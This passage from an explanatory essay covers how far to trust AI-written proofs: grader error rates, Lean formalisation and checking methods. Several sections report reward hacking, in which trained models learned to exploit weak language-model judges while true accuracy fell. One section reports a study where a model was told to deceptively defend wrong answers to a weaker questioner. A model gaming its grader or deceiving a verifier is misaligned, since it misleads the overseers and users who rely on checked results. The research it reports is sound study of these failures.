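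In practice some attempts are valid. In the notation used earlier, a share v of the attempts is valid, and the grader accepts a share a of the valid ones and f of the invalid ones. Overall it accepts a share s = va + (1 − v)f. If a system makes n attempts and submits a random accepted one, the probability that it submits a valid proof is

(va / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ).

With GPT-5.5-xhigh's rates and 10 per cent of attempts valid, this gives:

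| Attempts | At least one is valid | System submits a valid proof | System submits an invalid proof | Grader rejects everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.0% | 7.9% | 24.0% | 68.1% |
| 8 | 57.0% | 23.6% | 71.8% | 4.6% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 24.7% | 75.3% | 0.0% |

With 64 attempts, the system almost certainly generates at least one valid proof, but it submits an invalid one three times out of four. More attempts cannot raise its success rate above va / s, the share of accepted proofs that are valid.

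The table assumes that every problem is equally hard. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with about a billion parameters answered each question in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, 32 times. It was right 20.9 per cent of the time, but at least one of its 32 answers was right for 77.2 per cent of questions, so a perfect verifier would reach that rate. When the researchers flipped 10 per cent of the verdicts, the success rate fell to 53.1 per cent, and with 30 per cent flipped it was 28.7 per cent. For equally hard questions, the formula gives about 70 per cent when 10 per cent of verdicts are flipped. The measured rate is probably lower because nearly every accepted answer is wrong on questions that the model almost never gets right.

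An answer that passes only after many failures therefore deserves extra suspicion. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had experts recheck maths solutions that an automatic verifier had passed. When the model had needed two attempts to get both a pass and a failure, 28 per cent of the passed solutions were wrong. This rose to 35 per cent for three or four attempts and 49 per cent for five to eight. Two model judges that rechecked the solutions marked only 12.6 and 24.4 per cent wrong in the five-to-eight group.

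### When the grader's score becomes the reward

Using a grader to select among a model's answers doesn't change the model. In reinforcement learning, the grader scores several of the model's answers to a problem, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the grader tends to overlook some kind of mistake, the model learns to make it more often. Provers have exploited bugs in Lean in the same way, but a developer can fix a bug in Lean and recheck every proof. A model grader is harder to fix because nobody has a complete list of the mistakes it overlooks.

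*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this process mathematically. The reward depends only on how many answers the verifier accepts, so training can raise it by producing more correct answers or more errors that the verifier accepts. Suppose the verifier initially accepts half of the answers, and a fifth of those are wrong, so 40 per cent of all answers are correct. After training it accepts 80 per cent, but three fifths of those are wrong. The reward has risen from 50 to 80 per cent, while the share of correct answers has fallen from 40 to 32 per cent.

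Errors that the grader accepts can also reinforce themselves, because the more common they are among accepted answers, the more they influence the next training step. But this doesn't always happen. In one simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness improved along with the reward when errors made up 10 per cent of accepted answers at the start. When they made up 30 per cent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 per cent it fell throughout. Training on a fairly accurate grader can therefore improve correctness, at least for a while.

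The training record alone cannot show which of these is happening, because it would contain the same prompts, answers and scores if every accepted answer were correct. Moya and colleagues prove that, for a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer, a monitor with only this record cannot detect accepted errors, however much data it has. Detecting them requires other evidence, such as human checks of some accepted answers.

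The researchers also tested the theory by training a language model with half a billion parameters to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only part of each answer, but an answer was correct only if every digit was right. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of test answers, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. This was close to a worst case, because the researchers had put a misleading shortcut in the prompts and had already shown the model examples that used it. When they checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2 per cent of test answers were correct.

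### Small models against small judges

That verifier was a simple program. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) instead used language models as judges when training two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K. A judge received the problem and the solution, but not the known answer, and scored whether the final answer was right. A separate program used the known answer to measure true accuracy.

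The table shows the results for the 0.5-billion model, which answered 33 per cent of 200 test problems correctly before this training. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80 per cent of correct answers.

| Judge | False acceptance rate before training | False acceptance rate, steps 101–150 | True accuracy at step 150 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16.1% | 47% | 33% |
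| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 26.5% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 44.9% | 99% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.2% | 76% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 45.0% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 26.8% | 89% | 21% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 43.0% | 99% | 2% |

Three of these judges started with error rates similar to GPT-5.5-xhigh's on VerifierBench. By the end of training they accepted between 76 and 89 per cent of wrong answers, although the judges themselves had not changed. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 57 per cent of the model's test answers before training and 91 per cent afterwards, while the model's true accuracy fell by eight points.

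The fooled judges mostly accepted fluent solutions with a wrong setup or an arithmetic error. One was correct until the last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

Wang also ran the same training with the true answer as the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, compared with an average gain of at most 3.7 points under the judges. The smaller model did not clearly improve even with the true reward, so the judges were not necessarily the reason it failed to improve under them. But its accuracy stayed at about 32 per cent with the true reward, so the falls to 2, 9 and 11 per cent do seem to come from training against weak judges.

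A judge can be exploited even when it is more capable than the model being trained. Wang compared a 0.5-billion-parameter model under a 3-billion judge with a 1.5-billion model under a 7-billion judge. The first judge had the larger advantage over its model but was exploited 3.5 times sooner. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be exploited less in the end (rank correlation −0.69). With only 12 combinations of model and judge, though, Wang could not formally separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of the capability gap between judge and model.

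Only one judge in the study was smaller than the model it graded, and the result was inconclusive. Wang reports that *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which tests debate as a remedy, used a judge weaker than the model, and that the model exploited an even weaker judge faster.

### Which flaws a model finds

A serious flaw in a judge causes no trouble if the model never produces an answer that exploits it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which flaw a model will exploit first by multiplying how often the model produces each kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepts it.

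Suppose a model writes 256 answers per training step. If 4 per cent have a flaw that the judge misses 60 per cent of the time, about six of those answers are rewarded at each step. If 0.3 per cent have a different flaw that the judge misses 90 per cent of the time, the average is less than one per step. Training should therefore amplify the first flaw sooner, even though the judge is more likely to miss the second.

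The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems with whole-number answers. A judge compared each answer with a reference, and a separate program checked whether the answer was actually correct. They studied 14 known kinds of empty or evasive answer that some judges accept. The model produced these by itself only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so they first trained it on varying amounts of examples.

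A flaw counted as exploited if wrong answers of one kind that the judge accepted rose, as a share of all test answers, by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 of 36 runs. The product of the two rates predicted which flaw would be exploited first in all 12, while the judge's acceptance rate alone predicted it in only 6. Overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether a judge would be exploited. The model exploited a judge with 97.9 per cent accuracy in all three runs, but exploited the less accurate model from which that judge was developed in only one of three.

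All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The training method compares each answer with others to the same problem, so when the judge rejects most of them, an accepted answer gets a large boost. Here the boost was about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. Research proofs are mostly hard in this sense. But the exploits were crude non-answers, and the experiment doesn't show how quickly a model would find subtler flaws in a judge of long proofs.

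Outside mathematics, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, and a computer can work out exactly which ones were decisive. The true score rewards an explanation for naming the decisive features and penalises it for naming others. When trained on the score from an imperfect verifier, which checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, the model learned to name about eight features when three would do. Its score from that verifier reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised the true score to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

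In the same study, training against a language-model judge did no measurable harm. The true score ended at 0.865, close to the average for training with the exact reward. Before training, this judge had ranked explanations fairly accurately and scored them slightly too low on average. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single run with one judge. The damage from the flawed verifier also varied a lot, with a loss relative to training with the exact reward of 0.218 in the original experiments but only 0.017 to 0.096 when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated them with different software and models.

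*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that better graders help, this time on medical and science questions. No program could determine the truth, so the study compared the training grader's scores with those of a panel of reference graders. When GPT-4o-mini was the training grader, its scores rose sharply while the panel's improved much less and levelled off. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, both scores rose together. Even then, the panel rejected 15 to 28 per cent of the new credit from the training grader, though this share did not grow during training.

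Changes to the training method can also reduce exploitation of the grader. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the scores a judge gave to GSM8K answers kept rising although true accuracy peaked early. Limiting how sharply training could exploit the reward reduced the problem.

### How labs train on proofs in ordinary language

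Researchers can measure the damage exactly on school problems because the answers are known. But a proof has to be right at every step, and developers who train models on proofs in ordinary language can usually check this only with another grader.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (November 2025) trained a verifier to predict the scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 that experts had given to AI-written proofs. But the verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof by predicting the right score and inventing an error to justify it. They therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported errors exist and justify the score.

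The model that writes proofs must also assess its own work. The proof's score makes up 76 per cent of its reward, and an accurate self-assessment makes up the other 24 per cent. If the verifier gives a proof 0.5 and the model also gives it 0.5, with a sound explanation, the reward is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 = 0.62. If the model instead gives the proof a perfect score of 1, it earns at most half the credit for self-assessment, so the reward is at most 0.50. The model therefore gains by reporting a flaw, but only if the verifier has also detected it.

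As the proofs improved, the verifier needed harder examples to learn from. In the last two rounds of training, the system labelled these without people. It ran many checks on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm any reported errors. If no check turned up a confirmed error, the proof got a score of 1. If every check missed a flaw, training on that score would have taught the next verifier to accept similar flaws. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but don't give the rate of agreement.

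For the hardest competition problems, the system kept revising its proofs until one passed all 64 checks or it ran out of rounds. Experts marked the results and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. So the training produced real ability. But DeepSeek's own verifier scored several of the other tests, and the paper doesn't report how the verifier's false acceptance rate changed during training.

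*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller model of the same name, with 4 billion parameters. The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to write a seven-point marking scheme for each of about 5,000 olympiad-style problems. GPT-OSS-20B then marked the proofs during training, because it was fast and did nearly as well as a larger grader in early tests. For the final evaluation they used Gemini 3 Pro instead, so flaws specific to the training grader were less likely to inflate the results.

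QED-Nano was first trained to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. From the end of that stage to the end of reinforcement learning, its score rose from 33.3 to 44.9 per cent on one set of proofs but only from 39.5 to 40.0 per cent on another. Its score also rose from 57.5 to 67.5 per cent on problems with checkable final answers, which is good evidence of real improvement because that score doesn't depend on a grader's opinion of a proof.

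One experienced evaluator also read a sample of the proofs and found no clear evidence of reward hacking against Gemini 3 Pro. The evaluator's grades agreed with Gemini's on most problems, though Gemini's were occasionally slightly higher. The one large discrepancy was on a long calculation with an algebraic error. But the reward in training came from GPT-OSS-20B, not Gemini. Qu and colleagues don't report a similar check of the proofs GPT-OSS-20B accepted as training went on, or a false acceptance rate for either grader on the finished model's proofs.

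### From school problems to research proofs

The small-model experiments show that a grader's false acceptance rate can rise steeply when a model is trained against it, but their figures can't be used to predict the rate for a frontier model. Wang's judges had at most 8 billion parameters and answered yes or no without reasoning first. Wang also left out a common penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. A frontier grader that works through a proof for many minutes should be much harder to fool.

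Evidence from a larger system is more reassuring. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system built from three versions of a 550-billion-parameter model, one of which had learned from model-graded proofs. At the 2026 Olympiad, the system made 384 attempts at each problem and revised the best ones if none passed all 16 checks. Its internal verifier estimated a total of about 32 points out of 42, and a separate panel of models that graded the proofs afterwards gave about the same total. The official graders awarded 30, enough for a gold medal.

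The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave one point each. The system got full marks on the other four problems. So heavy selection against a model grader did not produce a large gap here. But the models overrated exactly the proofs that didn't work, and the second panel made the same mistake as the first, which Moshkov and colleagues call a shared blind spot. Six competition problems are too few to estimate a false acceptance rate.

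Research proofs are often longer than olympiad proofs and rely on more background, so they have more places where a gap can go unnoticed, whether or not the model has learned to hide it. Experts can also seldom check enough of these proofs to notice that a grader has become less reliable. A frontier model could therefore exploit its grader less often than Wang's models did and still leave more undetected errors.

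Someone who receives a proof from such a model should find out which grader its developers used in training and avoid relying on it. A different grader helps only partly. Wang tested a Llama judge on wrong answers that the two larger Qwen judges had accepted, and it accepted some of them too.

The most direct evidence comes from having experts check a random sample of the proofs the grader accepts. If they find no errors in 100 proofs, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of accepted proofs are wrong. The experts in QEDBENCH took roughly 45 minutes per proof, so checking 100 would take about 75 hours. The sample has to come from the current model, because further training or more attempts can change the error rate.

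## Combine partial formal checks with informal ones

Many arguments fit a formal library only in part. Lean may have every definition an argument uses but lack a theorem the argument cites, or it may have the definitions to express the algebra but not the geometry. Lean's kernel can still check the part that fits, which leaves less for a grader or an expert to judge.

### Assume the missing theorem

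Mathlib states Fermat's Last Theorem, as `FermatLastTheorem`, but does not prove it, and few people will want to import Anthropic's 13-million-line proof. With conditional formalisation, an argument that uses the theorem can take it as an explicit hypothesis, and Lean then checks the rest of the argument.

Suppose an AI claims that the nth root of 2 is irrational for every n ≥ 3. If the root were a fraction p/q, it argues, then pⁿ = 2qⁿ = qⁿ + qⁿ, which Fermat's Last Theorem rules out. (There are much easier proofs, and this one doesn't cover square roots.) In Lean:

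```lean
import Mathlib

theorem root_irrational (flt : FermatLastTheorem) (n p q : ℕ)
    (hn : 3 ≤ n) (hp : p ≠ 0) (hq : q ≠ 0) : p ^ n ≠ 2 * q ^ n := by
  intro h
  have key : q ^ n + q ^ n = p ^ n := by rw [h]; ring
  exact flt n hn q q p hq hq hp key
```

The hypothesis `flt` is the missing theorem. Anyone relying on this certificate must read its statement as usual, and also trust that Fermat's Last Theorem is true and that `FermatLastTheorem` states it correctly. A mistake there could make the certificate worthless, because a false hypothesis implies everything. The faulty version `FermatClaim`, which allowed zeros, is false, so with it as the hypothesis Lean would also accept a proof that the root is rational.

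An author can instead declare the missing theorem as an axiom. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) explains that an axiom has no proof, but code can use it like a proved theorem. The `#print axioms` command lists axioms but not hypotheses.

A larger example began in May 2026, when OpenAI announced a counterexample to Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the number to grow only slightly faster than n, but OpenAI's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) describes a 33,087-line Lean proof that an AI wrote within about a week of the announcement. The proof initially assumed around 30 results, but the final version assumed only two, both textbook theorems from the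 1960s that mathlib lacked.

One of the two assumed theorems is the Golod–Shafarevich inequality, d² < 4r, which holds for every nontrivial finite p-group. Here d is the smallest number of elements that generate the group, and r is roughly the number of relations between them. If someone left out the word "nontrivial", the inequality would also have to hold for the trivial group, where d and r are both 0, and 0 < 0 is false. The proof built on that assumption would be worthless even though Lean accepted it. Buzzard did find errors in the first statements of the assumed theorems, and the company's system corrected them in a second round, but Logical Intelligence doesn't report what they were.

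Removing the last assumptions took far more code. Buzzard writes in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that the number theory behind the construction takes over 100 pages to prove on paper. On 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a Lean proof with no extra assumptions. GPT-5.6 Sol had written its 1.2 million lines in three weeks. This proof is about 36 times as long as the conditional one, though a different system wrote it and it may be less concise.

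Another project avoided the gap by proving a weaker result. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, a Lean package, refutes a version of the conjecture without the n^(1+δ) gain. The proof uses only elementary results and Lean's three standard axioms.

A formal proof can assume a statement that hasn't been proved. *ABC implies that Ramanujan's tau function misses almost all primes* (2026) assumes the abc conjecture as well as a proposition from an earlier paper, so its certificate doesn't establish the conclusion unless the conjecture is true. A paper can also cite known results without stating them in Lean. For *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026), an AI proved and formalised the central estimate, but the deep theorems that connect it to the result in the title are only cited. Lean therefore can't check whether the paper applies those theorems correctly,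 as it could if they were stated as hypotheses.

Comparing the assumptions with the original text is tedious but easy to organise. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) lists each hypothesis of a Lean theorem next to the matching assumption in the original text, and marks any that have no match. An author can check the list without reading any Lean proofs.

Conditional formalisation can't make up for missing definitions, because a hypothesis has to be written in terms that are defined in Lean. For the volume problem in Riemannian geometry, someone could assume the Bishop–Gromov inequality, but only after defining curvature, volume and geodesic balls.

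### Check single steps in Lean

Even when too many definitions are missing for that, some steps of the argument may still be ordinary algebra or logic. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage system that finds such steps in a proof written in prose, checks them in Lean and uses the results to locate the first error.

1. **Localisation.** A language model splits the proof into small moves without repairing anything, and records what is known and what remains to be proved before and after each one. It then gives each move a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The system takes the earliest move that scores above 0.6, along with up to six moves before it.
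2. **Verification.** The system turns each of these moves into a claim, such as "these cases cover everything" or "this equation follows from those two", and writes the claim in Lean. A model compares the Lean statement with the original and sends it back for revision if the meaning has changed. An agent then tries to prove the claim, or to disprove it if the move looked wrong. After ten minutes without success, the result counts as inconclusive. Purely numerical claims go to an ordinary algebra program instead.
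3. **Synthesis.** The system maps the results back to the steps of the original proof and reports the earliest step with solid evidence against it. If there is none, a language model weighs the evidence and decides.

Small steps matter because a strong prover can hide an error. If a proof goes from A to B and then from B to C, Lean might prove C from A in a different way even though B is false.

In one example, a proof reaches 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14, and concludes that a = 4/3. Lean proves that a cannot be 4/3. Doubling the second equation and adding the first gives 30a = 48, so a = 8/5. The paper's commentary wrongly gives 30a = 24 and a = 4/5. Lean didn't catch this error because the formal statement is only that a isn't 4/3.

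Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve on proofs that GPT-4o had written and experts had labelled. They compared it with GPT-5.4, the same model that FaithSieve used, reading each proof once:

| Proofs | Checker | Exactly right | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 350 olympiad-style | GPT-5.4 alone | 72.3% | 21.6% | 4.1% |
| 350 olympiad-style | FaithSieve | 81.4% | 9.2% | 4.1% |
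| 200 university | GPT-5.4 alone | 75.0% | 16.9% | 5.7% |
| 200 university | FaithSieve | 84.5% | 6.9% | 8.6% |

("Exactly right" means that the checker passed a valid proof or found the first wrong step of an invalid one.)

FaithSieve located errors better and rejected far fewer valid proofs, but it didn't accept fewer invalid ones. On the university set it passed 6 of the 70 invalid proofs, compared with 4 for GPT-5.4 alone, a difference that could easily be chance. On this evidence, it helps little if the main worry is false acceptances. The comparison also favours FaithSieve, because GPT-5.4 alone could write at most 64 tokens, too few for much reasoning. FaithSieve used 137 times as many tokens per problem as GPT-5.4 alone.

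FaithSieve's weak point is checking whether a Lean statement means the same as the original. When experts reviewed 135 Lean statements, they judged 20 unfaithful, and FaithSieve had accepted 13 of those. Some had extra assumptions and some were trivially true. The check is still useful, because when the researchers loosened it on the olympiad set, FaithSieve was exactly right 70.9 per cent of the time, slightly worse than GPT-5.4 without any Lean.

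The olympiad problems were all algebra and number theory. Wang and colleagues expect geometry and combinatorics, which they didn't test, to be harder because someone must first choose how to express a diagram or a counting argument in Lean, and a failure may come from that choice or from a gap in the library. Results varied among the university subjects. FaithSieve was exactly right on all 40 linear algebra proofs but on only 18 of 30 in convex analysis. In a field that mathlib barely covers, most checks would probably be inconclusive.

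### Make the informal check stricter

When few steps of a proof can be stated in Lean, a grader can still require a justification for every step, as a proof assistant does. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) has an agent rewrite each step in more detail and list what it uses from earlier in the proof and from outside it. Every outside result needs a proof or a precise source. To call a step flawed, the agent must show a specific error, such as a false statement, and then reconsider whether it is a real error or a quibble. The agent accepts the proof only if it has verified every step, and also rejects it after five rounds without progress.

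Sun tested this on 21 AI-written research proofs that experts had already judged. A rejection counted as correct only if the checker also pointed to a faulty step. The results are averages over three runs:

| Checker | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof at once | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
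| Step-level agent (also Codex 5.4) | 8 | 10 |

The agent accepted none of the ten invalid proofs, which is what a cautious user wants. But a checker that accepts a quarter of invalid proofs on average would still have about a 6 per cent chance of rejecting all ten. The three runs don't add much evidence, since they repeat the same proofs. In total the agent judged 18 proofs correctly, the same number as the much simpler method of checking sentence by sentence.

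Sun also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when simply asked to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". Gemini may have seen the problems and expert comments in training, since they are public. Either way, these proofs can't show that the elaborate method beats a well-worded prompt.

The three valid proofs that the agent rejected all relied on unwritten conventions. Two of them divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix that the problem calls positive semi-definite. Such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, but specialists assume the matrices in this problem don't. An author could fix this with one sentence stating the assumption.

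*Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) makes hidden assumptions easier to spot by rewriting a solution as a series of lists, each showing everything established so far. Every change from one list to the next must be justified by a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. For example, going from x² = 3x to x = 3 looks like routine algebra in prose. In Theoria, a judge checks only whether the computation justifies that change. It doesn't, because dividing by x requires x ≠ 0, which the earlier list doesn't include.

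On ordinary answers, the format made no measurable difference. Theoria approved 105 of 185 answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and 91.4 per cent of those matched the answer key. Two other models rated their confidence in each answer, and 92.4 and 93.3 per cent of their respective 105 highest-rated answers matched the key.

The format did help with planted errors. In 95 proofs with one deliberate mistake each, Theoria's judges caught 94.7 per cent and a judge that read the whole proof caught 83.2 per cent. Most of the difference came from hidden assumptions, where Theoria's judges caught 29 of 32 and the other judge caught 20. Both caught 19 of 20 arithmetic errors. A model generated the mistakes, though, and real ones may be harder to isolate.

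Theoria also made different mistakes from the other judges. Of the 14 wrong answers that Theoria or the judge Claude Opus approved, both approved only two. Of the 77 answers that both approved, 74 (96.1 per cent) were right. Requiring two different kinds of checker to agree therefore seems more useful than choosing between them, although it leaves more answers without a verdict.

### Require several passes to agree

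The cheapest way to make a grader stricter is to run it several times and accept a proof only if every run does. If the runs were independent, this would be extremely effective against invalid proofs and nearly as hard on valid ones. At GPT-5.5-xhigh's rates on VerifierBench, a run accepts 78.9 per cent of valid proofs, so eight runs would all accept a valid proof with probability 0.789⁸, or about 15 per cent:

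| Runs that must all accept | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 78.9% | 26.7% |
| 2 | 62.3% | 7.1% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 15.0% | 0.003% |

In practice, repeated runs of the same model are far from independent, because the model tends to overlook the same flaws. Wang and colleagues asked a small Qwen model for 241 separate verdicts on each of 200 solutions, and for 90 of the solutions it gave the same verdict every time.

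Kong and colleagues measured the effect with a verifier that they had trained on about 2,000 expert annotations. They used 94 proofs that they had kept out of its training:

| | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One run | 81.4% | 23.0% |
| Eight runs, if independent | 19.3% | 0.001% |
| Eight runs, measured | 79.4% | 15.0% |

Requiring all eight runs to accept a proof excluded almost no valid proofs, but it removed only about a third of the false acceptances. This would happen if every run accepted the same 15 per cent of invalid proofs and each run had about a one-in-eleven chance of accepting any of the others. In that case, more runs would not help. If half of the submitted proofs are valid, using eight runs instead of one raises the share of valid proofs among those accepted from 78 to 84 per cent. That improvement is worth eight times the computation,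 but it falls far short of certifying that an accepted proof is valid.

### Question the model that made the claim

All these methods check a finished text. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier asks for details and checks some of them. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Theorists have proved that some of these protocols catch a dishonest model, however clever, so they look promising for arguments that no person could check alone. The difficulty lies in the theorems' assumptions.

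*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) summarises the formal results on debate, in which an efficient program does the checking, occasionally consults a person, and treats the person's answers as correct. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc instead have the person do the checking and allow for mistakes. Their theorem requires a claim that is definitely true or false, a limit on how often a false claim survives a correctly performed check, and a minimum rate at which the person performs checks correctly. Both limits must hold whatever the model says.

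Some tasks have a random check with a known limit on the chance that a wrong answer passes. To check that two matrices A and B multiply to C, someone can pick a random vector x of zeros and ones and compare A(Bx) with Cx. If C is wrong, the two sides differ at least half the time, so a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five correctly run checks, each with a new random x.

Random checking is much less practical for a long proof. Zhang and colleagues consider a schedule with 100 requirements, one of which may fail, and the same arithmetic applies to a 100-step proof with one bad step. A random check finds the bad step with probability 1/100. If the person performs each check correctly 90 per cent of the time, a false claim survives a check with probability up to 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991. It takes 332 passed checks to bring 0.991ⁿ below 5 per cent, so it would be quicker to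 check every step. A valid proof is guaranteed only a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of surviving even 20 such checks.

Free conversation provides no such limits, so its value has to be measured by experiment. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answers to the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond and told it to defend wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that wasn't told about the deception, could question it for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted the wrong answer 12 times (6.1 per cent). When Sonnet was also told that its opponent was smaller and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 wrong answers (9.1 per cent), though this increase could be due to chance.

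Haiku accepted honest mistakes more often. When Sonnet answered the same questions in good faith, Haiku accepted 7 of its 47 wrong answers unchanged (14.9 per cent) and 101 of its 151 right ones. Sonnet probably made its honest mistakes on harder questions, which Haiku was also less able to judge. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32 per cent of the wrong answers and 25 per cent of the right ones, so its approval was not evidence of correctness.

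These tests cover one pair of models and two styles of deception, with no human verifier. They suggest that questioning helps when the verifier nearly understands the subject. A verifier is unlikely to be that close to understanding an argument at the edge of research in a field without a formal library.

### Which option fits which gap

| What is missing | What to do | What it establishes | What remains uncertain |
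| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A known theorem whose terms Lean can express | Assume it as a hypothesis | The conclusion follows from that theorem | Whether the theorem is true and correctly stated |
| A theorem and a few definitions | Write the definitions, then assume the theorem | The same, under those definitions | The new definitions as well |
| Most of the theory, though some steps are algebra or logic | Check those steps in Lean, as FaithSieve does | Those steps are right or wrong, if the translations are faithful | Every other step, and the translations |
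| Nearly all the definitions | Have a grader expand and source every step, or use a record like Theoria's | No guarantee, but hidden assumptions are easier to find | Shared errors, and valid proofs that rely on unwritten conventions |
| A grader strict enough to rely on | Require several runs to agree, preferably with different models or methods | Somewhat fewer invalid proofs get through | Flaws that fool every run |
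| The time to check a long calculation in full | Use random checks with a known detection rate | A limit on the chance of accepting a wrong result | Whether the person performs the checks correctly |
| The expertise to judge the argument alone | Question the model, or have two models debate | No guarantee outside the theorems' assumptions | Whether the judge understands enough to ask the right questions |

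## Decide how much to rely on each field's results

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model. Some came with Lean proofs and others with only the text, so the papers are not all equally reliable.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 major open problems. The papers concern 372 of them. OpenAI claims to have solved 63 per cent of those fully and special cases of another 27 per cent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

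The number of problems attempted affects how far to trust the papers without Lean code. Suppose the model correctly solved 340 problems and wrote a flawed proof for each of the other 3,660. A check with a false acceptance rate of 1 per cent would accept about 37 of the flawed proofs, so about one in ten accepted results would be wrong.

Published figures for the share of papers with Lean code range from 22 to 45 per cent. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives OpenAI's own count of 300 main results from 719 papers, or 42 per cent. In his Xena Project post, Buzzard says that around 45 per cent of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, which would be about 325 papers, but he also counts 290 theorems with Lean code. He doesn't explain the difference, which is probably because papers and theorems don't match one to one. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release,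 groups related papers into families and puts a Lean badge on the whole family. One family contains a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and separate papers on Max-Cut, Vertex Cover and other problems.

The code for about 38 of the 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main theorem, which leaves about 252, or 35 per cent of the 722 papers. This is close to the "about a third" in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) gives the lowest figure, 162 papers with a verified main result, or 22 per cent. But 162 is 44 per cent of the 372 families, so the site may have divided a number of families by the number of papers.

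These figures don't break down the Lean code by the release's 17 fields. The largest fields are theoretical computer science with 40 families, combinatorics with 37, and algebraic and complex geometry with 36. A reader could use the catalogue's badges to get a count for the first two, but a badge doesn't mean that every paper in a family has a formal proof.

### One short statement and one chain of papers

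Some of the results need very little trust. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. (The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November goes further for this function.) Leech and colleagues report that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses mathlib's own definition of the zeta function. The paper also covers a wider class of functions. For the zeta function alone, the statement could look like this:

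```lean
import Mathlib

theorem zeta_zero_free (s : ℂ) (hs : 7 / 8 < s.re) :
    riemannZeta s ≠ 0 := by
  sorry
```

Here `s.re` is the real part of s. The zeta function is infinite at s = 1, but Mathlib gives it a value of about −0.98 there. Since that value isn't zero, it causes no problem for the statement.

Another paper, on Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, argues that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof depends on two other papers in the release, and Leech and colleagues described both as unconfirmed on 10 October. If each of the three papers independently has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 86 per cent.

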